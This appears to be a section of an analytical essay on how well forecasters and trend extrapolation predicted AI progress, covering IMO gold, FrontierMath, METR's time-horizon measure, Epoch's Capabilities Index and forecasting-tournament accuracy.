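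Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit. Both men had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the result is only weak evidence about their wider views. Yudkowsky's ratio against the superforecasters is larger, at 7 to 1.

None of the 2022 forecasts tests extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extend. Christiano said so at the time, and noted that few people had invested in theorem proving. A useful series of results began only in July 2024, when AI reached the silver-medal standard. In 2025 the best models solved every problem except the sixth. In 2026 several AI systems got a perfect score of 42, as the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Someone who saw the 2024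 result and expected one more step within a year would have been right, but with only 12 months' warning.

The score needed for gold is the standard AI has to meet, as Lee Sedol's strength was in the Go match, and it changes every year. A contestant needs to solve four problems in some years and five in others. The types of problem also matter, since software can often solve geometry problems and inequalities by brute calculation. One commenter on Christiano's post, a former jury member for a similar contest, noted that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems of 2015 and still had no hope of solving the hardest one. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good AI would become would have been unsure of the result by about one problem out of six. With four contests, AI also had four chances of an easy year.

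The wording also caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano explained on Manifold that he had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The original problems came in three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch added a harder Tier 4 in July 2025.

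In a survey around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best score on the original tiers at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record was 2% when the survey opened and jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%.

Traders who could revise their forecasts during the year did worse. In February 2025, prices on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* implied a median forecast of about 57%. By October, traders put a 57% chance on the final score being below 35%. Their median had gone from 16 points too high to at least 5 points too low. They may have extrapolated from the most recent progress each time, first the jump with o3 and then the slower months that followed.

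FrontierMath Tier 4 surprised people far more. The best score on launch day was 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

In February 2026, prices on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* market implied a median of 64% for the end of the year. By May, the median had risen only to 68%. These forecasts were 34 and 30 points too low. Both times, traders put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%, which gives a Brier score of 0.92.

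Would a trend have done better? Raw percentages are a poor thing to extend, for the same reason as win rates in Go. The Elo formula can convert them into a rating gap by treating the problems as opponents:

gap = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

At launch the best model was 470 points behind the problems. In May traders still saw a 12% chance of the record ending the year below 50%, so it was presumably below 50% at that time too. Models had therefore gained at most 470 points in the ten months since launch, or 47 a month. At that rate, the record would be at most 88% at the end of December. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 644 points ahead of the problems.

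That is better than the traders' 68%, but still too low and too late. From May to September, models gained at least 644 points, or 160 a month. This calculation is rough because the problems vary in difficulty and Epoch revised the tier between the two scores. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the period before September 2026, so its forecasters got no score for one of the year's biggest surprises.

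On a benchmark, the threshold is whatever score the question names. How good a model must be to reach 90% depends on the last few problems it has to solve, and some of those may be faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, and all the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the full set. The best model scored 80.9%, while forecasters in the 2025 survey had expected 88%, partly because they thought models would quickly climb to a ceiling of around 90%.

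### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has built a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. It measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, constructed it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer could score automatically. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours.
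2. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and took the average time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they relied on estimates.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
5. They plotted the length at which each model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon, against its release date.

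The curve in step 4 is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. This is the Elo formula with tasks as opponents, since the difference between the two logarithms acts as the rating gap. A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The AI itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

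The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Extending this trend, they expected AI to reach a one-month horizon (167 work hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also suspected that progress had sped up since 2024.

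In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks and found that growth had sped up, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table starts from o3's two-hour horizon on the new tasks and extends it at each rate.

| Model | Date | 207-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
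| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 11 hours | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6 hours | 10 hours | 22 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 hours | 31 hours | 113 hours | About a work week |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the last measurement, which comes from METR's November 2026 update. If a work week is 40 hours, the original trend line would not have reached GPT-6 Astra's level until about September 2027, a year after the model did. Even the shortest doubling time in the published interval, 166 days, would have put that date in spring 2027. The interval covered uncertainty about the average rate since 2019, but not the chance that the rate would change.

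As with the handicap records in Go, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of years. The 2019–2025 data gave a forecast that was too slow, and the data since 2024 gave one that was much too fast. The data since 2023 came closest, but nobody could have known that in advance.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the fast trend would slow that year or the next, once companies were using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. By Faisal's account, the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November.

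#### A reliable slope and an unreliable level

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's January revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The new task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

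METR then ran out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The September row in the table therefore uses different tasks from the other rows.

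ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days each would shift the date of any milestone by about five months.

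#### Who is Lee Sedol here?

Unlike Go, METR's scale has no human champion whose defeat would mark a milestone. One month of work is a round number, and reaching it would not by itself mean that AI could do anyone's job. The people METR timed were new to each project. When METR gave contractors some of its own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict.

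A month of a contractor's work may thus equal only 9 to 33 hours of work by an experienced employee. If the milestone is a month of the employee's work, AI needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 10 to 18 months at 131 days each. This uncertainty about the threshold is larger than most of the uncertainty about the curve.

The gap may be even wider for work that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To predict when AI can run a research project, a forecaster needs to know how much such judgement matters, and can't learn that from the time horizon for well-defined software tasks.

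### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to an ordinary rating. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks by giving each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

The benchmarks act as opponents of different strengths. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high rating, even if it hasn't taken the same tests as other models. When models reach the top of one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

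In January 2026 the index covered 37 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the record would reach 169 by the end of the year, which is almost exactly where it would be if the trend continued in a straight line.

The formula can also convert a forecast of the index into a forecast for one benchmark. Cotra calculated that an index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath tiers, though she expected the real score to be nearer 80%. For Tier 4, she used the score the index implied, which was presumably below 85% because Tier 4 is harder. By September the actual Tier 4 score was 97.6%. Either models had scored well above 169 on the index, or Tier 4 was easier for them than its difficulty on the index suggested.

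The index rates AI models but not people, so a forecaster has to define the milestone another way, such as by choosing a score on one benchmark or converting the index into METR's time horizon. A five-point error in the threshold moves the predicted date by about four months.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, April 2026) used similar combined scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. The formula fitted 14 recent models closely, with an R² of 0.977. But METR's measurements stopped being reliable at 16 hours, so nobody can say how accurate the forecast was.

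A close fit between two sets of benchmarks doesn't show that either predicts performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data on tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios equal about five doublings, a delay of nearly two years if each doubling takes 131 days. Naam also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. At that slower pace, the delay would be longer.

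### How accurate are AI forecasts?

Famous surprises make forecasters look worse than they are. Reviews of whole sets of questions avoid some of this bias.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd's forecasts were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. Their average log score was 0.70, on a scale where an even spread scores zero. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17. Forecasts made two years ahead were about as accurate as those made less than a year ahead.

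Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. A forecaster who had predicted benchmark scores from computing power might have made two errors that partly cancelled out. However, Prieto warns that some of the questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that hardly anyone used for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a comparison between human forecasts and simple rules. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

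This is probably the best evidence for extrapolation, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, and many were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, where a trend line does well almost automatically. On four AI questions, including one on the IMO, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

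A more recent panel had the same problem. Its median expert predicted that the top score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers already judged that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

The 421 people who forecast FrontierMath so well did better on most benchmarks. Nearly three-quarters of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they were probably more willing than most people to believe in fast progress.

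| Measure | Around the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, original tiers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
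| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that forecasters' judgement caused the errors in their Cybench predictions. Some wrote that the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because these would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

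Extrapolating from earlier growth underestimated revenue. Many people doubled or tripled the starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. The starting figure was also out of date, though even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The method had mixed results on METR's time horizon. In mid-January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from Opus 4.5, which METR then rated at 4 hours 49 minutes. From there, the long-run trend, with a doubling time of 207 days, gives 18 hours by the end of December. The faster trend that METR published two weeks later, with a doubling time of 131 days, gives 40. Cotra's prediction was more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than the faster one.

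Cotra also made ten predictions about specific tasks, from beating a Pokémon game to organising a wedding. When she reviewed them in August, AI was passing these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. It was well ahead in mathematics but roughly on schedule in logistics and video, a difference that a single measure of AI progress would not have shown. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

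Extrapolation has a better record than unaided judgement on measures with several years of data, but it did not help with forecasting the IMO in 2022, and it was too slow when progress on Tier 4 and METR's tasks sped up. These cases are not independent tests, because most of them depended on advances in the same few language models, so a method that happened to assume faster progress would look good on nearly all of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge how well calibrated its methods are. They also note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, which left little time to establish a trend.
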